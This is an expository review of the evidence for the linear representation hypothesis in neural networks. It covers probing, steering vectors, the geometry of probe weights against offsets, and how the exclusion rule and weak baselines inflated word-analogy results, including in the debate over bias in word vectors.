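# How much probing and vector arithmetic prove about what a neural network represents

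## What it means to say a network represents a concept as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks store concepts, such as whether a text is in French or whether a statement is true, as directions in the space of their internal activity. The idea has become popular because simple classifiers can often recover a concept from this activity, and because arithmetic on a network's vectors sometimes gives meaningful results. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The hypothesis interests AI safety researchers because a direction for deception, if a network had one, might let them detect and suppress lies.

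In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 16 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. In a substantial fraction of these papers, researchers assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools rather than testing it. People have meant quite different things by the hypothesis, and how much the popular results prove depends on which meaning is used.

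### The basic terms

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied sentiment by giving Yelp reviews to LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, and recording the activation of each review's last token at layer 14.

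Researchers train a probe to predict some property from a network's activations, without changing the network. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. As Lee and colleagues recount, probes for whether a stone was black or white reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent. Whether the network appeared to represent the stones linearly depended on how the experimenter defined the concept.

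An offset is the difference between two vectors, such as "Paris" minus "France". A difference of means is the difference between two average activations, such as the average over true statements minus the average over false ones. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations during a run to change the output, for instance from English to French. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a dictionary direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model wrote more about the bridge.

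### Five claims under one name

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three meanings of "linear": a concept can be a shared offset, something a probe can measure, or something a steering vector can change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. They distinguish a displacement version (constant offsets), a decoding version (linear probes), a superposition version (activations as sums of feature directions) and a subspace version (concepts that may need more than one dimension). An auditor also needs to know whether the network uses the direction and whether the direction keeps its meaning on new inputs, and none of these versions settles either question.

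A concept is linearly readable at a layer if some set of weights w makes the sum w·h track it, where h is the activation. The evidence for this is a probe's performance on held-out examples. Sadeghi and Becker's best directions for truthfulness and sentiment scored an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in three models, meaning that a random positive example outranked a random negative one at least 96 percent of the time. Such scores do not establish that changing the concept shifts the activation by a constant offset. For example, changing "he" to "she" might add (1, 3) to the activation in one sentence and (1, −3) in another. The first coordinate reveals the gender both times, but the two shifts point more than 140 degrees apart. A probe can also pick up features that are correlated with the concept. Park and colleagues point out that if the French texts in a dataset are mostly about men, a probe for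 French may come to include maleness.

The offset claim is that when two inputs differ only in the concept, subtracting one activation from the other gives roughly the same vector v for every such pair. (Park and colleagues require only a common direction and let the length vary.) The evidence for this claim is agreement among the differences from many pairs, preferably including pairs not used to estimate v. Such agreement shows how one concept enters the activation but not how the network organises everything else, so it falls well short of showing that whole activations are sums of feature directions.

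*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states that larger claim formally as f(x) = Az(x), where f(x) is the activation for input x, the columns of the matrix A are the feature directions, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. All but a few entries of z(x) are zero. The main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, when they can rebuild an activation with little error from a few dictionary entries that make sense to a human reader.

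A weighted sum cannot always read features back from a sum of directions, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They give each feature a representation vector a, which says how the feature enters the activation, and a probe vector b, which recovers it. The probe for feature i returns the sum of z_j(b_i·a_j) over all features j, where z_j is the value of feature j, so every other active feature whose representation vector is not perpendicular to b_i alters the reading. If at most k of m features are active at once, a non-linear method can recover them from a number of dimensions on the order of k log(m/k). Linear probes need at least the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), which grows almost with the square of k. A network could therefore store its features as a sum of directions but use too few dimensions for linear probes to recover them.

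A feature can be present in the sum without the network using it. Later layers multiply the activation by their weights, and if those weights are perpendicular to a feature's direction, the feature contributes nothing to the output, even if a probe or a dictionary detects it clearly. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this with LLaMA-2 models, which are now several generations old. They estimated a direction from true and false statements, and altering activations along it made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

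Even a direction that passes this test may not keep its meaning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 from yes/no questions. After a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day", false answers scored as factual and true ones as non-factual. The researchers then refitted the direction with opposite-day examples in the training set. The new direction still worked on general science questions throughout a long conversation about whether the model was conscious, but it reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). In separate steering experiments, the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects on the model's behaviour at different points in a conversation. The effect was much weaker when the context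 was an explicit science-fiction story, and Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the representation changes with the role the model is playing.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong hypothesis, while the weak one is so loose that hardly any evidence could refute it. They propose that each claim should specify the model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept, because a result for one feature or model may not hold for another.

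### Why a probe's weights are not an offset

Probe weights and an offset are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers as long as the activation. Yao and colleagues show the difference by asking what happens to each when we rewrite the activations in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, where A is any invertible matrix.

The offset v = h₂ − h₁ becomes Ah₂ − Ah₁ = Av. The probe's weights change differently, because the probe should give each input the same score as before. Since h = A⁻¹h′, the old score wᵀh equals wᵀA⁻¹h′, so the new weights are A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Similarly, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the number for every distance by 100 and divides every price per unit of distance by 100.

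Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting weights into offsets is consistent under every change of coordinates A, except the rule that always returns zero. This is because, for any non-zero vector proposed as the partner of w, some change of coordinates moves that vector but leaves w unchanged.

An inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, can link the vector that measures a concept to the vector that steers it, but it is an extra assumption. With the ordinary inner product, comparing the direction of a probe with the direction of an offset makes sense as long as coordinates change only by rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling. Adding the probe's weights to an activation also requires a fixed scale, because the weights then act as a displacement of a certain length. Park and colleagues proposed a "causal" inner product, under which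 concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are at right angles, and the measuring vector and the steering vector coincide. Their theory covers only the final layer, as Lee and colleagues note, and most probing and steering happens in earlier layers.

One objection is that training produces one particular network with one particular set of coordinates, so its angles are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who wants to attribute the geometry to more than a single training run must show that it stays the same across runs.

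### A worked example: 39 degrees

Imagine activations with just two coordinates. Examples without a concept average (0, 0) and examples with it average (1, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each class both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. If the classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, the best linear probe is the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ times the difference of means Δμ:

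Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1/0.36) × (1, −0.8)

The probe points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference of means. It gives the second coordinate a large weight, even though that coordinate has the same average in both classes and can't distinguish them on its own.

These exact numbers arise if a second feature, say formality, varies independently of the concept and enters the activations along (0.8, 1) with variance 1, and random noise adds variance 0.36 to the first coordinate. The probe's weights (1, −0.8) are perpendicular to (0.8, 1), so formality doesn't affect its score. Using the probe instead of the difference of means keeps the gap between the class averages at 1 but reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.6, which raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

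Adding the probe's weights, (1, −0.8), to an activation as a steering vector adds 1.64 units of the concept and subtracts 0.8 units of formality. If later layers respond to both, the text also becomes less formal. The second weight causes this side effect, though it is also what cancels formality when the probe is used as a detector. Adding (1, 0) changes only the concept, but when (1, 0) is used as a detector, formality affects every score because the second weight is zero and cannot cancel it.

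The angle between the difference of means and the probe's weights depends on the coordinates. Doubling the first coordinate changes the difference of means to (2, 0) and the weights to (0.5, −0.8). The two vectors are then 58 degrees apart, although the probe gives every example the same score as before.

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed a case in which two conditions differed in only one recording channel, but the best classifier gave twice as much weight to the other. They warned that a surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place. To correct for this, they multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example above, this gives a vector along (1, 0).

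Real models show the same split between detection and steering, though less consistently. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions ranging from a covariance-adjusted probe to the difference of means, and compared how well they steered when each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. Detection was best near the probe end; at the difference of means, AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. For truthfulness, the best probe direction moved the models' answers only 21 to 64 percent as far as the difference of means did. For sentiment, it steered about as well. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that in LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained probes detected best and differences of means steered best for deception and for high-stakes situations. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user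 who is wrong, which they trace partly to the data. The geometry explains why the two vectors can differ, but which one steers better also depends on how later layers process the added vector, and only a test on the model's output can show that.

Probe weights are also less stable than the difference of means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times on overlapping parts of the data and compared the least similar pair of results. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another for the probe weights, against 0.99 for the difference of means. Someone who has only a trained probe and wants to steer with it would do well to apply Haufe and colleagues' correction first, then measure the effect on the model's output rather than rely on the probe's score.

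## How the scoring of word analogies inflated the results

The best-known evidence for constant offsets comes from word vectors, which are older and simpler than a language model's activations. Researchers train a small network to predict which words appear near each other in a large body of text, and keep one vector for each word, usually a few hundred numbers long. Unlike an activation, this vector is the same in every sentence. Words used in similar contexts, such as "king" and "queen", end up with similar vectors.

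*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) states that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector whose closest word is "queen". Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) stated that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word. Both papers mention elsewhere, in parentheses, that the search for the closest word skips the three words used in the arithmetic. The method nearly always fails without that rule.

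### The offset method and the exclusion rule

An analogy question has the form "a is to a* as b is to ?", for example "man is to woman as king is to ?". The offset method takes the difference between the first two vectors, adds it to the third, and answers with the word x that has the largest

cos(x, b + a* − a), where x may not be a, a* or b.

If the two pairs had the same offset, so that a* − a = b* − b, the sum a* − a + b would equal b*, the right answer. A high score on many such questions therefore looks like evidence that a relation has a constant offset.

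To measure this, Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test, now known as the Google set, with 8,869 semantic questions (such as countries and capitals) and 10,675 syntactic ones (such as singulars and plurals). Only the exact word counted as correct, not a synonym. Their best model answered 65.6 percent correctly. Random guessing is a poor comparison for this score, because the right answer is often one of the closest words to b. The result seemed remarkable because a random guess from a vocabulary of a million words would almost never be right.

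Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed why closeness to b matters so much. If every word vector has length 1, ranking words by the formula above is the same as ranking them by

cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a).

The method looks for a word that is similar to b and a* but different from a. The word most similar to b is b itself, with a similarity of 1. When a and a* are close together, any word's similarities to them nearly cancel, so b usually scores highest unless a rule excludes it.

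A little algebra gives the exact condition for b* to beat b without the rule:

(b* − b)·(a* − a) > ½|b* − b|²

For b* to rank above b, the offset from the first pair has to move b more than halfway towards b*, measured along the line between them. If the two offsets are equally long, they must point less than 60 degrees apart. This is a demanding test, since two random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly always within about ten degrees of perpendicular. Equally long offsets 70 degrees apart would be far more similar in direction than chance would produce, but b would still rank above b*. A failure without the rule therefore does not show that the pairs share no direction, although with the rule the method can succeed even when they share none.

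Even among the permitted words, closeness to b can decide the answer. In an example from Levy and Goldberg, the method returned "Mosul", a large Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq" for "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?". Iraq was slightly more similar to England than Mosul was (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul was much more similar to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631), and this larger difference decided the sum.

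### A right answer from an unrelated offset

Suppose b, "apple", has the vector (1, 0, 0) and b*, "apples", has the vector (0.9, 0.436, 0). The offset from b to b* is (−0.1, 0.436, 0). Suppose the other pair in the question has the offset (0, 0, 0.3). The two offsets are perpendicular, so the pairs have no direction in common.

Adding the second offset to b gives (1, 0, 0.3), which has a cosine of 0.96 with "apple" and 0.86 with "apples". The nearest word is "apple", so the method has failed. But the rule excludes "apple", so "apples" becomes the answer if no other word has a higher cosine. The test then records a correct answer, although the offset contributed nothing to it. Subtracting the offset gives (1, 0, −0.3) and the same two cosines. Leaving the offset out also gives "apples", because it is the closest permitted word to "apple".

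If an offset of the same length pointed from "apple" towards "apples", the sum would have a cosine of 0.99 with "apples" and 0.95 with "apple", so "apples" would score higher even without the rule.

### How much of the score needs the offset

*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) tested how much real scores depend on this effect. Linzen ran the Google set on three sets of word vectors, which were trained on Wikipedia and other web text and differed in how many neighbouring words the network had to predict. Without the exclusion rule, the nearest word to b + a* − a was b in 93 percent of cases and a* in 5 percent, so at most 2 percent of the answers could have been right.

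Linzen then kept the rule but discarded parts of the question. The simplest baseline ignores a and a* and returns the nearest neighbour of b. It scored 70 percent on plurals with the vectors trained on five words to each side. A second baseline subtracts the offset instead of adding it, and it still scored 45 percent on plurals. As in the toy case, a plural is often so close to its singular that almost any small change to the singular's vector will find it. High scores on plurals therefore mostly show that the two forms have similar vectors.

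Linzen also reversed the questions, so that "Chicago is to Illinois as Sacramento is to ?" became "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to ?". Reversing a question flips both offsets but leaves their lengths and the angle between them unchanged, so a score that measured only how well the offsets agree would stay the same. Accuracy on US cities fell from 69 to 17 percent, and on the capitals of well-known countries from 90 to 53 percent. States contain many cities, which helps to explain the first drop but not the second, since each of those countries has one capital. Across categories, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points. The offset method tended to lose accuracy on reversal in the same categories as the nearest-neighbour baseline (the correlation was 0.72), which suggests that much of the change came from the words around the answer.

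The offset method did beat the baselines in every category, and on average by a wide margin:

| Words on each side used in training | Offset method | Lead over the nearest neighbour of b | Lead over a baseline that ignores a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 42 points | 41 points |
| 5 | 60% | 36 points | 29 points |
| 10 | 58% | 33 points | 26 points |

With the five-word vectors, returning the nearest neighbour of b would have scored about 24 percent, and searching near b + a* about 31 percent. Roughly half of the 60 percent could therefore be reached without a, and so without an offset. Of the three sets, the two-word vectors had the lowest score but the largest leads over these baselines, so a researcher choosing by raw accuracy would have passed over the set with the most evidence for constant offsets.

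The overall accuracy also depends heavily on which relations the test includes. Of the 19,544 questions in the Google set, 4,524 are about world capitals and only 506 are about gender. Within one set of vectors, the offset method's accuracy ranged from 13 to 90 percent across categories.

Linzen agrees that a person answering "man is to woman as king is to ?" would not say "king" either, so the exclusion rule is sensible if the aim is to solve analogies. But if the aim is to learn how the vectors are arranged, the rule cannot count as a property of the vectors, because the programmer adds it to the search. Linzen recommended that researchers report the baselines alongside the score, or use measures that compare the offsets more directly.

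### Answers that lie further away

If the method succeeds largely because b* is close to b, it should do worse when b* is far from b. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested this on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has about 98,000 questions covering 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The relations are of four kinds, with ten of each: inflection ("student" and "students"), derivation ("home" and "homeless"), dictionary relations such as synonyms and antonyms, and facts about the world.

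With the exclusion rule in place, accuracy rose steeply with the similarity between b and b*. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the results were as follows:

| Cosine between b and b* | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5% |

Vectors trained with word2vec, the software that Mikolov and colleagues released, followed the same pattern. A benchmark's score therefore depends on how many of its answers lie near b. The pattern alone does not prove that the offsets are irregular, because pairs with very similar vectors are often inflections, and inflections might also have the most consistent offsets.

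Accuracy was 59.5 percent for inflection, 26.3 percent for world knowledge, 10.2 percent for dictionary relations and 8.2 percent for derivation. (In the body of their paper, Rogers and colleagues print three of these as 0.59, 0.26 and 0.08 percent. Those figures are proportions with a percent sign added by mistake, as the tables in the appendix make clear.)

Without the exclusion rule, overall accuracy fell from 26.1 to 6.0 percent, and accuracy on inflection fell from 59.5 to 10.5 percent. But for inflection, the right answer was still among the three nearest words 72 percent of the time, often just behind the words that the rule normally removes. The rule can also lower a score. The right answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to ?" is "white", which the rule excludes.

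Rogers and colleagues found more direct evidence that offsets are irregular. They searched for "remarry" ten times, each time starting from "marry" and adding the offset from a different pair of verbs with and without "re-". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so only the offset could change the result. The prefix means much the same in all ten pairs, but only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". "Acquire" and "reacquire" led to "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" to "betrothed", and "appear" and "reappear" to "marries". Some pairs missed narrowly. For example, with "invest" and "reinvest", "marries" had a cosine of 0.59 and "remarry" 0.57.

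The vectors may still contain the information. Rogers and colleagues also tried a method that trains a classifier on examples of the target class, such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", and then searches for a word in that class that is close to b. Its accuracy was 44.3 percent with the exclusion rule and 44.7 percent without it. The comparison is not quite even, because this method learns from many pairs and the offset method uses only one. Still, the result fits the distinction between the decoding and offset claims.

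### What the offset adds

Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, tried to isolate the offset's contribution on 152,251 questions from four test sets. They scored each question by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on. Their baseline used the answer's rank among the neighbours of a* or b, whichever was better. Choosing the better of the two requires knowing the answer, so this baseline can't be used to solve new analogies and is harder to beat than the nearest neighbour of b alone.

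The offset method improved on the baseline by an average of 0.420 for named entities such as countries and capitals, 0.345 for inflection and 0.106 for derivation. For the meanings of ordinary words, including synonyms and part–whole relations, the average gain was zero. The main exception was pairs of male and female words, which had large gains, so the famous example of "king" and "queen" belongs to one of the few kinds of word meaning for which adding an offset helps. Finley and colleagues suggest that the method works when the two words' contexts differ in only a few other words.

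Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, addressed the same question by measuring information in bits, each of which halves the number of possible answers. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 400,000 takes about 18.6 bits. On the Google set, knowing that the answer is close to b supplied an average of 15.3 bits, which left roughly ten candidates. The offset supplied another 1.8 bits, which left roughly three. For the dictionary relations in BATS, adding the offset lost about one bit, which roughly doubled the number of candidates.

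The small share that the offset supplies, 1.8 bits, is quite compatible with offsets that are consistent across pairs. Montalvão also worked through an imaginary vocabulary in which every word belongs to a pair and all the pairs have nearly the same offset. Even in that vocabulary, the analogy provides only about one bit, because knowing the offset only narrows the answer to words that can end a pair, which are half of all words.

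Levy and Goldberg tried using direction alone to solve analogies. For "man is to woman as king is to ?", this meant choosing the word x for which the direction of x − king was closest to that of woman − man. Accuracy on the Google set dropped from 62.7 to 14.5 percent. They explain that this method is likely to find feminine words that have nothing to do with royalty. On another test, which supplied a list of related word pairs to rank, direction alone did better than the usual method, by 44.8 to 38.5 percent. Direction does carry information about the relation, but not enough to pick one word out of a whole vocabulary.

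They also ran the test on vectors built without a neural network, in which each number records how strongly a word is associated with a particular neighbouring word. The offset method scored 45.1 percent on these and 62.7 percent on the neural vectors. When they multiplied and divided the three similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, which stops one large term from dominating, the count-based vectors scored 68.2 percent and the neural ones 66.7 percent. Much of what the analogies reveal is therefore already present in how often words occur together. A good score shows that a network's vectors have preserved those patterns, but not that the network has organised its concepts in a way of its own.

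### "Man is to doctor as woman is to ?"

The exclusion rule had its most public effect in the debate about sexism in word vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found the analogy in the title of their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They also reported that "father" is to "doctor" as "mother" is to "nurse". Researchers and journalists have often repeated such examples as proof that the vectors are biased.

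Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the software could not have given the unbiased answer. The order of addition makes no difference, so "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" is the same sum as "man is to woman as doctor is to ?", and the rule bans "doctor". When they changed the code to allow the question's own words, the answers changed:

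| Question | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

However, the right-hand column is not evidence that the vectors are free of bias. Without the rule, the method tends to answer almost any question with a word from the question itself, which is why accuracy on the Google set fell from 74 to 21 percent in the same experiments. (That is still well above Linzen's result, so the size of the drop depends on the vectors.) The method would probably return "doctor" for mildly biased vectors as well as for unbiased ones. A question of this form therefore provides little evidence about bias, with or without the rule.

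Besides using the standard method, Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a formula that takes "she" and "he" and searches for pairs of words whose difference points in a similar direction, as long as the two words are fairly close to each other. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half rated 72 pairs as appropriate to gender, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 as stereotypes, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". Because the formula selects both words, the researcher has less freedom to pick a provocative question. But a word paired with itself has a difference of zero and gets the lowest useful score, so the formula cannot in practice return "doctor" and "doctor".

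The formula's answers also depend on settings that have little to do with gender. Nissim and colleagues applied it to "man is to doctor as woman is to ?". With the original settings of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who started from the 50,000 most frequent words, the answer was "midwife". With 25,000 words it was "nurse", and with 100,000 it was "gynecologist", which is number 51,839 and so was missing from the original list. With 25,000 words and a stricter limit on how far the answer could be from "doctor", it was "doctors".

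Researchers may also pick out answers that fit their expectations. Nissim and colleagues recount that in 2019 Manzini and colleagues published the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but had accidentally reversed the question. Their vectors had paired "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". Even with the question reversed, they had found an answer in a list of top results that seemed to fit the stereotype. After they corrected the mistake, a word from the question itself would have ranked above the answer they reported in five of their six new examples.

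Nissim and colleagues still hold that word vectors contain human biases and that the field should address them. The better evidence in Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper doesn't use analogies. They measured how far the vector for each occupation lay along the direction from "he" to "she", and separately asked crowd workers whether the occupation was stereotypically male or female. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.51. The occupations' positions along this direction also had a correlation of 0.81 with their positions in GloVe vectors trained on different text. With this method, "doctor" can come out as neutral, and the results would still be evidence of bias if the offset from "he" to "she" differed from that of every other pair of words.

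## Measuring whether offsets are consistent, in word vectors and in language models

An analogy can fail when the offsets agree fairly well and succeed when they are unrelated, so measuring their consistency requires a different test. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explained why the usual score is misleading and proposed two replacements. They tested them mainly on the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, using the 40 relations in BATS.

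### Three parts of an analogy score

Write o_a for the offset a* − a and o_b for the offset b* − b. If we ignore the lengths of the vectors, the offset method's score for the right answer is (b + o_a)·b*. Since b* is b + o_b, this splits into three terms:

b·b* + o_a·o_b + o_a·b

The term b·b* is the similarity within the pair, for example between "China" and "Beijing". The term o_a·o_b is the agreement between the two offsets, which the test is meant to measure. The remaining term, o_a·b, is the same for every candidate answer, so it cannot affect which word is chosen. When Fournier and colleagues averaged each term over the questions in a relation, similarity within the pair was the largest. The agreement between offsets was positive for every relation, but almost always smaller.

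They also corrected an explanation that Rogers and colleagues and other critics had hinted at, namely that the method tends to return b because the offset is too short to move it anywhere. The offsets within a relation have similar lengths, so if the offset from "China" to "Beijing" is long enough, the one from "France" to "Paris" should be too. Offsets are also about as long as the word vectors. (Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are exactly 1 apart.) Adding o_a therefore moves b a long way, but usually in a direction where there is no other word, so b remains the nearest one.

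### The offset concentration score

The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs in a relation. For N pairs, with every offset o rescaled to length 1, it is

1/(N(N − 1)) × the sum of o_i·o_j over all i and j with i ≠ j.

The score is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and close to 0 if they point in random directions. For inflection in word2vec it was .295, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees between offsets. Equally long offsets must be less than 60 degrees apart for b* to rank above b, so unsurprisingly, accuracy on inflection fell from 68.6 to 9.9 percent when Fournier and colleagues allowed the input words as answers.

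An average cosine of .295 is still far higher than random directions would produce. But the average can be positive just because the countries are in one place and the capitals in another, even if the offsets don't match each country to its own capital. Suppose "France" is at (0, 0), "China" at (0, 1), "Paris" at (5, 1) and "Beijing" at (5, 0). The offsets from the countries to their capitals are (5, 1) and (5, −1), which have a cosine of 0.92. Yet adding France's offset to "China" gives (5, 2), which is closer to "Paris" than to "Beijing".

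### The pairing consistency score

To separate these two patterns, Fournier and colleagues compared the true pairs with wrong pairs made from the same words. The calculation for one relation goes as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between the offsets of every two true pairs. With 50 pairs, this gives 1,225 cosines.
2. Keep the starting words in place and shuffle the others, so that "France" might go with "Beijing" and no word keeps its true partner. Compute the same cosines for these wrong pairs.
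3. Compute the AUROC for telling the two sets of cosines apart, which is the chance that a random cosine from the true pairs is higher than a random one from the wrong pairs.
4. Repeat this with 50 different shuffles and take the average.

The result is the pairing consistency score. It is 1 if the true offsets always agree better than the wrong ones and 0.5 if they agree no better. In the example above it would be 0, because swapping the two capitals makes the offsets exactly parallel.

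The table shows the results for word2vec. For the last column, Fournier and colleagues paired starting words from one relation with end words from another relation of the same broad type, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs.

| Type of relation | Pairing consistency | Offset concentration, true pairs | Offset concentration, shuffled pairs | Offset concentration, mismatched categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
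| Inflection | .851 | .295 | .111 | .147 |
| Derivation | .679 | .156 | .088 | .120 |
| Encyclopedic (facts about the world) | .559 | .198 | .170 | .260 |
| Lexical (synonyms, antonyms and so on) | .539 | .031 | .015 | .093 |

For encyclopedic relations, the offsets were more concentrated for mismatched categories (.260) than for true pairs (.198). Pairing random starting words with the real end words still gave .204. Concentration fell to .000 only when both words were random. A researcher who compared the true pairs only with pairs of random words would have found a strong regularity, but most of it did not depend on how the words were paired. Pairing consistency was about .5 for all of these artificial sets, as it should be.

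Pairing consistency depends somewhat on how similar the words in each pair are. Two mismatched words differ in many ways at once, which makes their offset longer and any shared component a smaller part of it. Relations whose words are more similar did tend to have higher scores. But similarity alone should not raise the score much, because if the offsets of the true pairs had no component in common, they would be about as unrelated to each other as the offsets of the wrong pairs.

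The two kinds of test also rank relations differently, as the results for GloVe show:

| Type of relation | Accuracy with the exclusion rule | Accuracy without it | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 64.5% | 22.4% | .860 |
| Derivation | 16.7% | 2.2% | .710 |
| Encyclopedic | 28.1% | 12.2% | .623 |
| Lexical | 8.0% | 0.8% | .550 |

GloVe does better on encyclopedic relations than on derivation when judged by accuracy, with or without the rule, but worse when judged by pairing consistency. Fournier and colleagues suspect that the higher accuracy comes from the clustering of words such as countries and capitals. The two measures can also rank sets of vectors differently. Numberbatch, whose makers added information from a database of general knowledge, had the highest pairing consistency on inflection (.924) but an accuracy of only 36.0 percent, compared with 68.6 percent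 for word2vec.

The analogy test was a poor measure, but some of the regularity people inferred from it was real. That regularity is strong for inflection, moderate for derivation and slight for most kinds of meaning. Because the score only compares rankings, a high value means that true offsets reliably agree better than wrong ones. The true offsets may still agree too weakly to be useful for arithmetic.

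Human judgements give some independent support for the weak results on word meaning. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) collected ratings of how similar the relations in two word pairs were, for more than 5,000 comparisons. The cosine between offsets predicted the ratings best for relations such as "soldier" and "gun", and failed completely for similar words ("car" and "auto") and for opposites. Part of the problem may be the assumption that a pair of words has only one relation. People rated "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" as fairly similar when they saw them in that order (4.76 out of 7) but not in the opposite order (2.36), whereas the cosine is the same whichever pair comes first.

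### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

Fournier and colleagues also tested the vectors that GPT-2, an early language model, looks up for each token before its first layer. Their pairing consistency was .651 for inflection but only .513 for encyclopedic and .508 for lexical relations, barely above chance. These results reveal little about activations in later layers, where a model combines each word with its context. Vector arithmetic in those layers raises the same questions as before about whether the input words could count as answers and whether a simpler baseline or wrong pairs would do as well. *Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020) extended the offset method to vectors for whole sentences but still excluded the inputs from the possible answers.

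Park and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the offsets directly. They studied the unembedding vectors of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. The model has one of these vectors for each token and compares them with its final activation to choose the next word. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, of which 22 came from BATS, four were translations between languages, and one paired common words with rarer synonyms. For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the other pairs for the same concept and measured how far the pair's own offset extended along that average. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the true pairs aligned with the average much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

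Leaving each pair out of the average it is compared with is important, because including it raises the cosine. Fournier and colleagues calculated that even 50 unrelated offsets have an average cosine of about 0.14 with their own mean. For a relation with an offset concentration of only 0.198, the same formula gives 0.46, which makes the offsets look much more consistent.

The comparison group is the weak point, because Park and colleagues used 100,000 random word pairs instead of re-pairing the words within a concept. Random words are the only baseline for which Fournier and colleagues found no concentration. Re-pairing would hardly have changed the average result, though, because the mean of the differences "queen" − "king", "woman" − "man" and so on is the mean of the female words minus the mean of the male words, however the words are paired. The estimated direction would stay the same,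 and the average distance that the pairs extend along it would shift only slightly.

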